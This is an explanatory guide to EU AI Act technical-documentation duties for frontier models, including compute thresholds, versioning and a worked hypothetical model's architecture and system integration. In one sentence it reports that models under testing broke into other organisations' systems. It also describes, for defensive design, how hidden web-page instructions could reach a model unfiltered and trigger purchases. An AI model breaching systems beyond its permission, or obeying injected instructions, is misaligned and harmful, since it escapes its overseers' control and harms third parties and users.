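# Documenting frontier AI models: what developers must record about architecture, evaluations and mitigations, and why records are kept for ten years

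## What frontier AI developers must document, and for whom

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on each one. The documentation covers what the model is for, how the company built it and how it performed in tests. For the most capable models, often called frontier models, the company must also record its safety evaluations and the steps it took to make the model less dangerous. Most of this documentation stays in the company's files until a regulator asks for it, and the public sees little of it.

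The fullest rule on these records is Measure 10.1 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a rulebook of July 2025 that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four things that a signatory will draw up and keep up to date:

1. a detailed description of the model's architecture, meaning the design of the network itself;
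2. a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, including how the software components feed into one another, as far as the company knows this;
3. a detailed description of the evaluations it ran under the Code's safety chapter, with their results and strategies;
4. a detailed description of its safety mitigations, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering what goes in and comes out.

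The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, receives the descriptions only on request. Signatories keep them for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

A signatory must write these four descriptions before anyone asks for them. Measure 10.1 also requires it to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in its risk management, and its reasons for relying on a particular best practice or a newer method. These further records can be kept in different places, and the company may compile them once a request arrives. A model's file is all the technical material that the developer keeps on that model for regulators.

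### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model, as defined alongside the online text of *Article 55* of the Act, shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are obvious examples.

The Act classifies some of these models as posing systemic risk, which it defines as a risk that is specific to the most powerful models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale as other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

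The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or commissions one, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the EU market means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this includes offering it as a download, through a cloud service or through an API (a connection through which other software calls the model). Purely internal use can also count if the process is essential to a service that the company provides to others. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those based inside it.

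### From Article 53 to Measure 10.1

The documentation duty starts in *Article 53*, which applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider must draw up technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, and give information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) and information on its architecture and use, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

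*Annex XI* sets out the minimum contents of the technical documentation in two sections. Section 1 applies to all providers. It requires a general description of the model that covers its intended tasks, the kinds of system it suits, its acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. Providers must also document the training process, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, the computing power used, and the energy consumption. How much a provider has to write depends on the model's size and risk profile.

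Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. Providers must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including their criteria, metrics, results and method for identifying its limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning, and the architecture of the surrounding system.

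Article 55 requires most of the work documented under Section 2. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Article 55 also requires them to document adversarial tests and incidents. But the list of what belongs in the technical file comes from Article 53, through the annex, so the Code cites both articles as the basis for Measure 10.1.

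The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* divides the documentation the same way the annex does. Measure 1.1 covers Section 1, and Measure 10.1 covers Section 2. For Section 1, the Code's Transparency chapter (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a standard form. Signatories must record at least the information listed in the form, which the Code calls the Model Documentation, whether or not they use the form.

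Section 2 and Measure 10.1 match less closely than this division suggests. The measure's item on integration repeats the annex nearly word for word, but requires a signatory to describe only what it is aware of, which matters when thousands of other companies build on a model. The item on safety mitigations is broader than the annex, which mentions alignment and fine-tuning but not, for example, input filters or limiting access to vetted users. Measure 10.1 has no separate item on adversarial testing, which the Code treats as a method of evaluation. The detailed description of the model's architecture comes from Section 1. The standard form recommends only 20 words there on architecture and 100 on the design specifications, so a frontier model's full technical description belongs in the records kept under Measure 10.1.

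None of this changed when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, altered many other provisions. The Commission's online edition labels new and amended passages, and Article 53 as consolidated on 27 July 2026 has no such label. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), reproduces Articles 53 and 55 unchanged. The most closely related change is in Article 56, under which the Commission replaces the AI Office and a board of member states in judging whether a code of practice is adequate.

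### Providers that do not sign

The Code is voluntary, but the articles it is based on are binding. The Commission lists 21 companies as full signatories on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, nor are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Chinese developers of well-known open-weight models. A provider that does not adhere to the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

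xAI, the developer of Grok, is a mixed case. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Measure 10.1 applies to it and Measure 1.1 does not. It has to keep the detailed records on architecture, integration, evaluations and mitigations as the Code describes them, and find its own way of satisfying the Commission on the basic documentation.

Even for providers that sign the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code's objectives state. A European harmonised standard would carry more weight once one exists, because a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the obligations the standard covers.

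How much freedom a non-signatory has in practice is less clear. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from them that the Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation already, and either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, so this interpretation comes from the providers' side. If it is right, the AI Office judges even companies that declined to sign the Code against it, and a non-signatory would be wise to have something equivalent to the four descriptions on file.

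The ten-year period also applies to many non-signatories. Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Only providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

### Which reader gets which document

Signatories provide the Measure 10.1 records only on request, but they must send two other documents to the AI Office without being asked. One is the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a company's standing account of how it manages severe risks across its models. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, based largely on a model's capabilities, and outlines the mitigations for each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far, and sets out who is responsible for what. Signatories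 must approve the Framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. They reassess it at least once a year. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, outlines such a Framework with separate headings for record keeping and public documentation.

The other is the Model Report, which covers one model, or several if their risk assessments can't be understood separately. In it, the company must argue, with evidence, that the model's risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues call for all the evaluation results that help in understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company also describes its safety mitigations and their limitations, and its security mitigations, which protect against theft and unauthorised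 access and are not covered by the four descriptions in Measure 10.1. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The company generally updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

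The AI Office already has a lot of information about evaluations and mitigations before it requests anything. The records required by Measure 10.1 mainly add technical detail. A Model Report needs only a high-level description of the architecture. On integration, it covers the company's assumptions about how others will use the model, while Measure 10.1 requires a description of how the components actually connect.

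Downstream providers get a different selection of information. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that they need to understand a model to build it into their products and meet their own legal obligations. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum they must receive. This resembles the first part of Annex XI but adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with outside hardware and software and how long an input it can take. The list does not include safety evaluations or mitigations as such, although model providers must also give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

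The standard form has three boxes for each item, showing whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Only the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters. The others get a range, the highest being "more than a trillion". Only the AI Office and national authorities can obtain the description of the training process. The hardware a model requires is marked for downstream providers only.

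| Reader | Document | Basis | How the reader gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | System card or model card | Voluntary under the AI Act | The company publishes it, usually at release |
| Public | Summary of training content | Article 53(1)(d) | The company publishes it, using the AI Office's template |
| Public | Summarised Framework and Model Report | Measure 10.2 | The company publishes them if assessing or mitigating systemic risk requires it |
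| Downstream providers | Annex XII information | Article 53(1)(b), Measure 1.2 | The company supplies it unprompted, and normally answers further questions within 14 days |
| AI Office and national authorities | Model Documentation | Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI Section 1, Measure 1.1 | On request; national authorities go through the AI Office |
| AI Office | Measure 10.1 records | Articles 53(1)(a) and 55(1), Annex XI Section 2 | On request |
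| AI Office | Full Framework | Measures 1.1 to 1.4 of the safety chapter | Within five business days of approval |
| AI Office | Full Model Report | Measures 7.1 to 7.7 | By the time the model goes on the market |

The public summaries in the third row have wide exceptions. Companies may remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

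The system card is the best known of these documents, and it developed from the model card, which predates all of the legal duties. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare them on ethics and fairness as well as performance. The proposal had nine sections, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), including training data, evaluation data, metrics and ethical considerations. Each card was meant to be a page or two long. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that its accuracy depended on the integrity of whoever wrote it, a point that *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) also discusses. Model cards became common, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 of them. For their largest models, developers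 moved to longer system cards, which also cover risks and safeguards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in March 2023. That November, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the governments of Italy, France and Germany suggested making model cards mandatory. The final Act requires far more technical detail than model cards contained, but the only part that every provider must publish is the summary of training content.

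## Deciding which models and versions need a file

A model needs a file if it is general-purpose, has reached the EU market and is not covered by the open-source exception. The file must contain more if the model poses systemic risk. Most of the detailed rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

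### General-purpose models on the EU market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numbers, so the Commission supplies a rule of thumb. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech is excluded because it can do only one job. A model trained with less computing than the threshold still counts if it is unusually versatile. Models above the systemic-risk threshold exceed 10^23 operations by a factor of at least a hundred, so this rule matters mainly to small developers.

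The next question is whether the model is on the EU market. The European Commission counts models offered through downloads, cloud services, APIs, chatbots and phone apps, as well as copies installed on a customer's own servers. Internal use also counts if it affects the rights of people in the EU.

A model sold outside the EU can still reach the EU market. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Korean company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Europe. The developer is then the provider and must keep the file, unless it has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU. If it has, the Korean company becomes the provider and takes on the documentation duties, even though it did not train the model.

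### The open-source exception

Providers that qualify for the open-source exception do not need a technical file. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

Many models that people call open do not qualify for the exception. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a research-only licence fails, and so does one that requires a separate agreement once a product exceeds a set number of monthly users. Developers may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. They may also sell optional support or a premium version. But they lose the exception if the model is available only through a platform that charges or shows paid advertisements,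 or if they collect personal data in return for access, except for security purposes.

A model with systemic risk needs full technical documentation whatever its licence. A developer that has always released its weights, and has never had to keep a file, therefore needs one for its first model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

### Counting the operations

To find out whether a model crosses that threshold, the developer estimates its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For a standard language model, the usual approximation is:

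C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text the model trains on. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Take a model with 2×10^11 (200 billion) active parameters, trained on 2×10^13 (20 trillion) tokens:

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25

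This is more than twice the EU threshold but only about a quarter of the 10^26 operations at which the California and New York laws apply.

The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for each token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the number of operations depends on the active parameters, not the total. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters in total, a developer who put that total into the formula would get 1.2×10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the American laws applied as well.

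Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average utilisation. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method and expects developers to document their assumptions. In the example, a 30% error gives a range of about 1.7×10^25 to 3.1×10^25, all of which is above the EU line.

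As a general rule, developers count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), fine-tuning, and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. They must count the computing used to generate this synthetic data even if they later discard it. Suppose the example model generates 10^13 tokens of private training text and the developer keeps a tenth of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating all 10^13 tokens adds 4×10^24 operations and brings the total to 2.8×10^25.

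When developers count the compute used to train a model, they leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score the model's answers during training. If the model is distilled, meaning it is trained to imitate a larger "parent" model, they also leave out the parent's training. A distilled model can therefore gain much of a frontier model's ability while its own count stays below 10^25 floating-point operations.

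### Notifying the Commission, and contesting the label

Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since providers allocate chips and data well in advance, the Commission expects them to make an estimate before the large pre-training run starts. In the notification, they give the number of operations to two significant figures and explain how they arrived at it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting operations, because later training could take the model over it.

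A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category. The Act reserves the category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model trained with 2.4×10^25 operations could be well behind the leaders by the end of 2026, and benchmark results could help show this. The provider cannot argue that its safety mitigations have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, so it still has to prepare the full file.

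The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the category if it finds the model is as capable as the leading ones or has a comparable impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision.

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, use nearly the same tests. The law firm Davis Polk compares the two laws, and IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, sets out New York's definitions in detail.

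| | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | The Act presumes systemic risk, and the provider can contest this | The model is a "frontier model" by definition |
| Computing that counts | Everything that contributes to capabilities, including private synthetic data | The original training run and later training or fine-tuning |
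| Revenue test | None | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year |
| The example model (2.4×10^25) | Full technical documentation | Not covered |

In New York the revenue figure includes a developer's affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large company counts as large. The EU has no revenue cut-off, although the Code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways.

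The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 training operations matters a great deal when deciding which models need a file. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than that.

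A threshold of 10^26 can miss some of the most capable models available, and it misses more of a company's models the more efficiently that company trains. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has drawn the same conclusion, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10^26 threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

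The EU threshold is lower but has the same weakness. Kaplan's statement does not show how many Claude models fall below 10^25, but more frontier models will if training keeps getting more efficient. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. It can adjust the threshold or add benchmarks, and it can already designate individual models that fall below the threshold. But it must first know that such a model exists, and most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

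### One model, many versions

A provider can turn one pre-training run into a chatbot, a coding model and several upgrades with new version numbers. The European Commission treats all of these as the same model. A model's lifecycle begins when the large pre-training run starts and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The provider therefore draws up documentation once for each model and keeps it up to date, whatever names it gives its products.

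The Commission's April 2025 draft treated a provider's modification of its own model as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final guidelines apply the one-third test only to modifications by other companies, a change that the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) highlights. A provider could now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for the original pre-training and still have one model, with one file and one ten-year retention period.

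In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues write that versions of a model can differ in their fine-tuning, tools or mitigations. When signatories assess systemic risk, they must consider all the versions that together create it, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no mitigations, and any widely used versions. A version without mitigations may never be released, so a file that describes only the public product is incomplete. When a signatory compares two models, for example to argue that a new one is no riskier than an old one, "model" means a single version, and the file should identify which version of each model was compared.

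Neither the guidelines nor the glossary prescribes a layout. A sensible layout would start with a shared description of the architecture and pre-training, followed by a dated entry for each version recording its changes, evaluations and mitigations. The entries also help with the Model Report, because if a deliberate change undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable, the signatory must reassess the model and update the report before releasing the changed version.

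The Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Its rules on compute refer to parent models "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which suggests that a distilled version can sometimes be the same model as its parent. A smaller model that had a large pre-training run of its own is more naturally treated as a new model with its own file.

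### When another company modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 8×10^24 operations.

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so the modifier may be unable to know or estimate this figure. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a company that uses 5×10^24 operations to modify the example model is therefore a provider if the original developer has kept its compute secret, but probably not if the developer has disclosed it.

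The new provider's technical documentation covers only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification matters, because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. By the same logic, the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones, and a regulator would look in its file for evidence that it did.

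### When the file must exist

If a model reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, its provider needs the documentation from the day of release. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini still gave these dates in August 2026, after the EU had amended the AI Act, and advised companies to record why they think a model falls under one deadline or the other.

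The European Commission applies the later deadline to an older model throughout its lifecycle, so a new version number does not necessarily bring the deadline forward. If a developer released a model in June 2025 and has upgraded it since without a new pre-training run, the August 2027 deadline also covers the upgrades. However, the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply immediately to a third party that significantly changes an older model, although only for the modified model.

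Providers of older models do not have to retrain them to make up for past actions. If some information about the training data is missing or disproportionately difficult to retrieve, the provider must disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and its public summary of the training content.

### Models still in testing

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission has since asked both companies for information. Whether the Act covers a model during testing is disputed. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption places testing outside its scope.

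Under the text of the Act, a company that is still testing a model has a good argument that it has no duty to document it yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development activity before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. And the documentation duty falls on providers, who by definition place a model on the market. If that reading is right, neither the Commission's guidelines nor a voluntary code can impose the duty earlier, because neither is binding.

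The opposing argument is that the Act already applies to models before release, because some duties start then. Providers must notify the European Commission as soon as they know that a model will cross the threshold, often before training begins, which would be strange if the Act did not apply to unreleased models. The Act's recitals call for measures along the entire lifecycle, which the Commission interprets as beginning with pre-training. The Code's recitals on risk management expressly include development before release, so signatories have accepted this for themselves. A model that the public cannot use may also be on the market already if the company uses it internally for an essential part of a service.

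Which argument is stronger depends on the model. If the developer was testing a new version of a model it had already released, the Commission would regard both as one model on the market, and the exclusion would be hard to invoke. The answer is less clear for a new model that the developer plans to release. The developer must notify the Commission about it, but its other duties before release are open to argument. If the developer never intends to release the model and does not need it for its services, the exclusion fits well.

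Even the broader reading does not clearly require a finished file before release, because the Commission ties the documentation duty to models placed on the market. Waiting until release to start keeping records would still be a mistake. Samwald and colleagues warn that by the time a company notices a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or gone. A company that starts keeping records when pre-training begins will have them whichever reading prevails.

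New York has avoided part of this problem. Under the definitions that IRMI reproduces, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and a large developer's public framework must cover the risks of internal use. Davis Polk explains that large developers must also send the state's Department of Financial Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. But these rules apply only above 10^26 operations, so they would not cover an unreleased model the size of the one in the example.

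## Describing the architecture and how the model is built into systems

Engineers settle most of a model's design before pre-training begins, so a developer can write this part of the file first. Signatories summarise the design in Oliver and Bommasani's standard form, the Model Documentation Form, and describe it in detail in the Measure 10.1 records.

### Filling in the form

The example model from the compute calculations, here called Alder, also illustrates what goes into the form. Alder is a hypothetical mixture of experts with almost a trillion parameters, 200 billion of them active, trained on 20 trillion tokens. We assume that its pre-training ran on 20,000 chips, each averaging 4×10^14 operations per second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. The run then took about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, and used roughly 23,000 megawatt-hours of electricity.

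The table covers the form's main technical fields. Where readers get different levels of precision, it shows Alder's entries.

| Part | Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General type of architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Key design specifications, with reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model | Input and output types (text, images, audio, video) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
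| Model | Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model | Total parameters | 9.9×10^11 | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training | Stages, methods and what the training optimises for | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training | How and why the developer made the key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | Type and provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | How the developer obtained and selected it | Yes | Yes | No |
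| Data | Amount | 2.0×10^13 tokens | 2×10^13 tokens | No |
| Data | Scope and main characteristics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | Cleaning and other processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data | Checks for unsuitable sources and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute | Training time | 35 days, 7×10^5 chip-days | 1 to 3 months | No |
| Compute | Training operations | 2.8×10^25 | 10^25 | No |
| Compute | Method of estimating operations | Yes | Yes | No |
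| Energy | Electricity used for training, and how measured | 2.3×10^4 MWh | 2.3×10^4 MWh | No |
| Energy | Operations for a benchmark task after training | Yes | Yes | No |

To identify the model, the developer lists the publicly available versions that the form covers and, where it can, gives evidence of authenticity, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of the model's files). Downstream providers also get the maximum output size and short descriptions of the software and technical means they need to integrate the model.

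A developer that rents its chips may enter "N/A" for the energy used in training if it can't get the information it needs from the cloud company, but it should then record what was missing. For use after training, the form has a field for the number of operations a benchmark task takes, such as generating 100,000 tokens. It covers operations instead of electricity because electricity use depends on more than the model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating 100,000 tokens takes Alder roughly 4×10^16 operations.

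The form is much more thorough on data than on design. It recommends a total of 1,400 words for the data descriptions and 120 for the architecture and design specifications combined. It also has no field for active parameters, so a reader who applied the compute formula to Alder's total parameter count would get more than four times the figure in the compute field. The developer could explain the difference when describing its estimation method, but readers could check that explanation only with the detailed description.

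### Writing a detailed description of the architecture

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does not define "detailed". A practical test is whether an outside engineer could work out the model's size from the description alone.

Alder is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which lets each token use information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, the feed-forward block contains many parallel networks, called experts, and a small gate selects a few of them for each token. The model's width is the number of values that represent each token between layers.

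| Item | Thin entry | Adequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | "Transformer-based large language model" | 80 layers, each with one attention block and one mixture-of-experts block; width 10,240; vocabulary of 200,000 tokens |
| Attention | Nothing | 80 query heads (parallel attention units) share 8 sets of stored keys and values; 128 values per head |
| Experts | "Efficient mixture-of-experts design" | 32 experts per layer, of which the gate picks 6 for each token; each expert has three weight matrices of 10,240 × 12,288 |
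| Parameters | "Around a trillion" | 9.9×10^11 in total, 2.0×10^11 active |
| Inputs and outputs | "Multimodal, with a long context" | Text and images in, text out; at most 262,144 tokens of input and output combined |
| Numerical precision | Nothing | 16 bits per parameter in evaluations, 8 bits in the public API |
| Reasons | "Chosen for performance and efficiency" | For each main choice: the alternatives, the trial results and the date of the decision |

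The adequate entry passes the test. Most of Alder's parameters are in the experts, and the attention blocks and the vocabulary tables add the rest:

- experts: 80 × 32 × 3 × 10,240 × 12,288 ≈ 9.66×10^11
- attention: 80 × 2.3×10^8 ≈ 1.8×10^10
- vocabulary, for input and output: 2 × 200,000 × 10,240 ≈ 4×10^9

Together they total about 9.9×10^11. Each token uses 6 of the 32 experts, so the active count is about 2.0×10^11. With that count, the compute formula gives 2.4×10^25 operations, and the synthetic data accounts for the rest of the figure in the form. The AI Office could therefore check the compute entry without access to the model.

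The entry needs to give the reasons for the design just as precisely. While Alder processes a long input, it must keep the keys and values for every earlier token in memory. A full input of 262,144 tokens takes about 86 gigabytes with 8 sets per layer and two bytes per value, but would take about 860 gigabytes with a separate set for each of the 80 heads. This saving explains why the heads share sets, but a complete entry would also state how much worse the shared design did in trials on smaller models.

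Some of these details matter for safety. Evaluations that use only short inputs reveal little about how the model behaves near its maximum input length. If the public version runs at lower numerical precision than the version the developer evaluated, the file should identify both and record whether anyone compared them. The description should also state whether the model reasons in readable text, because some monitoring depends on that. The Code's examples of what a company should report to the AI Office in its Model Report include less legible reasoning and new architectures that make models markedly more efficient or capable.

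A short label such as "transformer" conveys less than it used to. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that architectures have moved away from the original designs, so a reader needs more than a high-level description.

### Describing how the components feed into each other

People rarely use a bare model. Suppose Alder's developer offers a chat assistant. A thin entry on integration would be: "The assistant combines Alder with safety filters, web search and memory." It names most of the components but leaves out the order in which they act. An adequate entry would follow a message through the system:

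1. A misuse filter, itself a small model, scores the user's message and blocks it if the score is too high.
2. A router sends short, routine questions to a smaller model and everything else to Alder.
3. The server assembles the text that Alder will read: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), up to 4,000 tokens of notes about the user from memory, the conversation so far and the new message.
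4. Alder answers or calls a tool, either web search or a program that runs code. The server adds the result to the text and runs Alder again, up to 30 times.
5. The misuse filter checks the finished answer.
6. After the conversation, the smaller model writes new notes to memory, which the server will use in step 3 next time.

The sequence shows a weakness that a list of components would not. Web pages enter at step 4, after the filter has checked the user's message, so if a page contains hidden instructions, Alder reads them unfiltered. If the smaller model then copies them into memory, they return in later conversations. The developer might add a check on tool results, and would record its tests of the filter with the other mitigations.

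Because of the router, some of the assistant's answers don't come from Alder. If a log lists only "the assistant", a reader can't tell which model gave a harmful answer, so the integration entry should include where the system records which model gave each answer.

Now suppose a travel company reaches Alder through the API and builds a booking agent. It writes its own system prompt, uses no memory, adds no misuse filter and gives Alder a tool that can pay for tickets. To save money, it sends only the latest 8,000 tokens of each conversation. The parameters are identical, but the behaviour differs:

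- A hidden instruction on a web page could produce a misleading answer in the chat assistant. In the booking agent it could buy a ticket.
- A customer who mentions at the start that she uses a wheelchair may later get an unsuitable hotel, because the travel company's software has cut her message. Alder could have read a conversation thirty times as long.
- Alder declines a question about tax in the booking agent because the system prompt limits it to travel, and answers the same question in the chat assistant.

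A single description of "how the model is integrated" can't cover every system, so the developer should describe each of its own products separately and then the main ways customers connect to the model. It already has to provide the system prompt in the Model Report. The research organisation GovAI interprets this requirement broadly. Its *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* includes among its criteria a system prompt for each of the company's own systems that use the model, such as its website, mobile apps and API.

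### What a provider can know about other companies' systems

Measure 10.1 covers only what the signatory knows about integration. The developer of Alder knows everything about how its own assistant uses the model, so it has no excuse for gaps there. It knows less about the booking agent. It receives the system prompt and a description of each tool with every request, although its contract may stop its staff from reading them. It can't see what the travel company's software does before the request or after the answer, and if it had released the weights for download, it wouldn't see the requests either.

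Real developers report the same difficulty. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and Writer, which sell models to businesses, say they lack important information about how much customers use the models and for what purposes.

Measure 10.1 does not expressly require a provider to ask its customers how they integrate the model. Elsewhere, however, the Code requires a signatory to update its Model Report if a material change in how others integrate the model undermines the report's conclusions, and a developer that never asks may miss such a change. A useful entry would separate what the developer runs itself, what it has learned from customers and what it assumes, with a date for each.

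Under Annex XII, information goes from Alder's developer to the travel company. The travel company would learn, for example, Alder's maximum input size, the technical means of connecting its tools, the model's intended uses and the kinds of system that suit it. The Transparency chapter has no matching channel for the travel company to describe its system to the developer. The safety chapter does require signatories to make it easier for downstream companies to report serious incidents, so the developer may first learn how the booking agent works from an incident report.

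### Component inventories and documentation standards

Two templates from 2026 can help with these descriptions, but neither is binding, and the one for architecture is still a draft.

The template closest to the integration entry is a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a piece of software and their suppliers. Security teams use it to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on the minimum contents of such an inventory for AI systems, in collaboration with the European Commission. It groups them into seven clusters:

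- metadata about the inventory itself
- the system as a whole
- models
- datasets
- infrastructure
- security
- performance indicators

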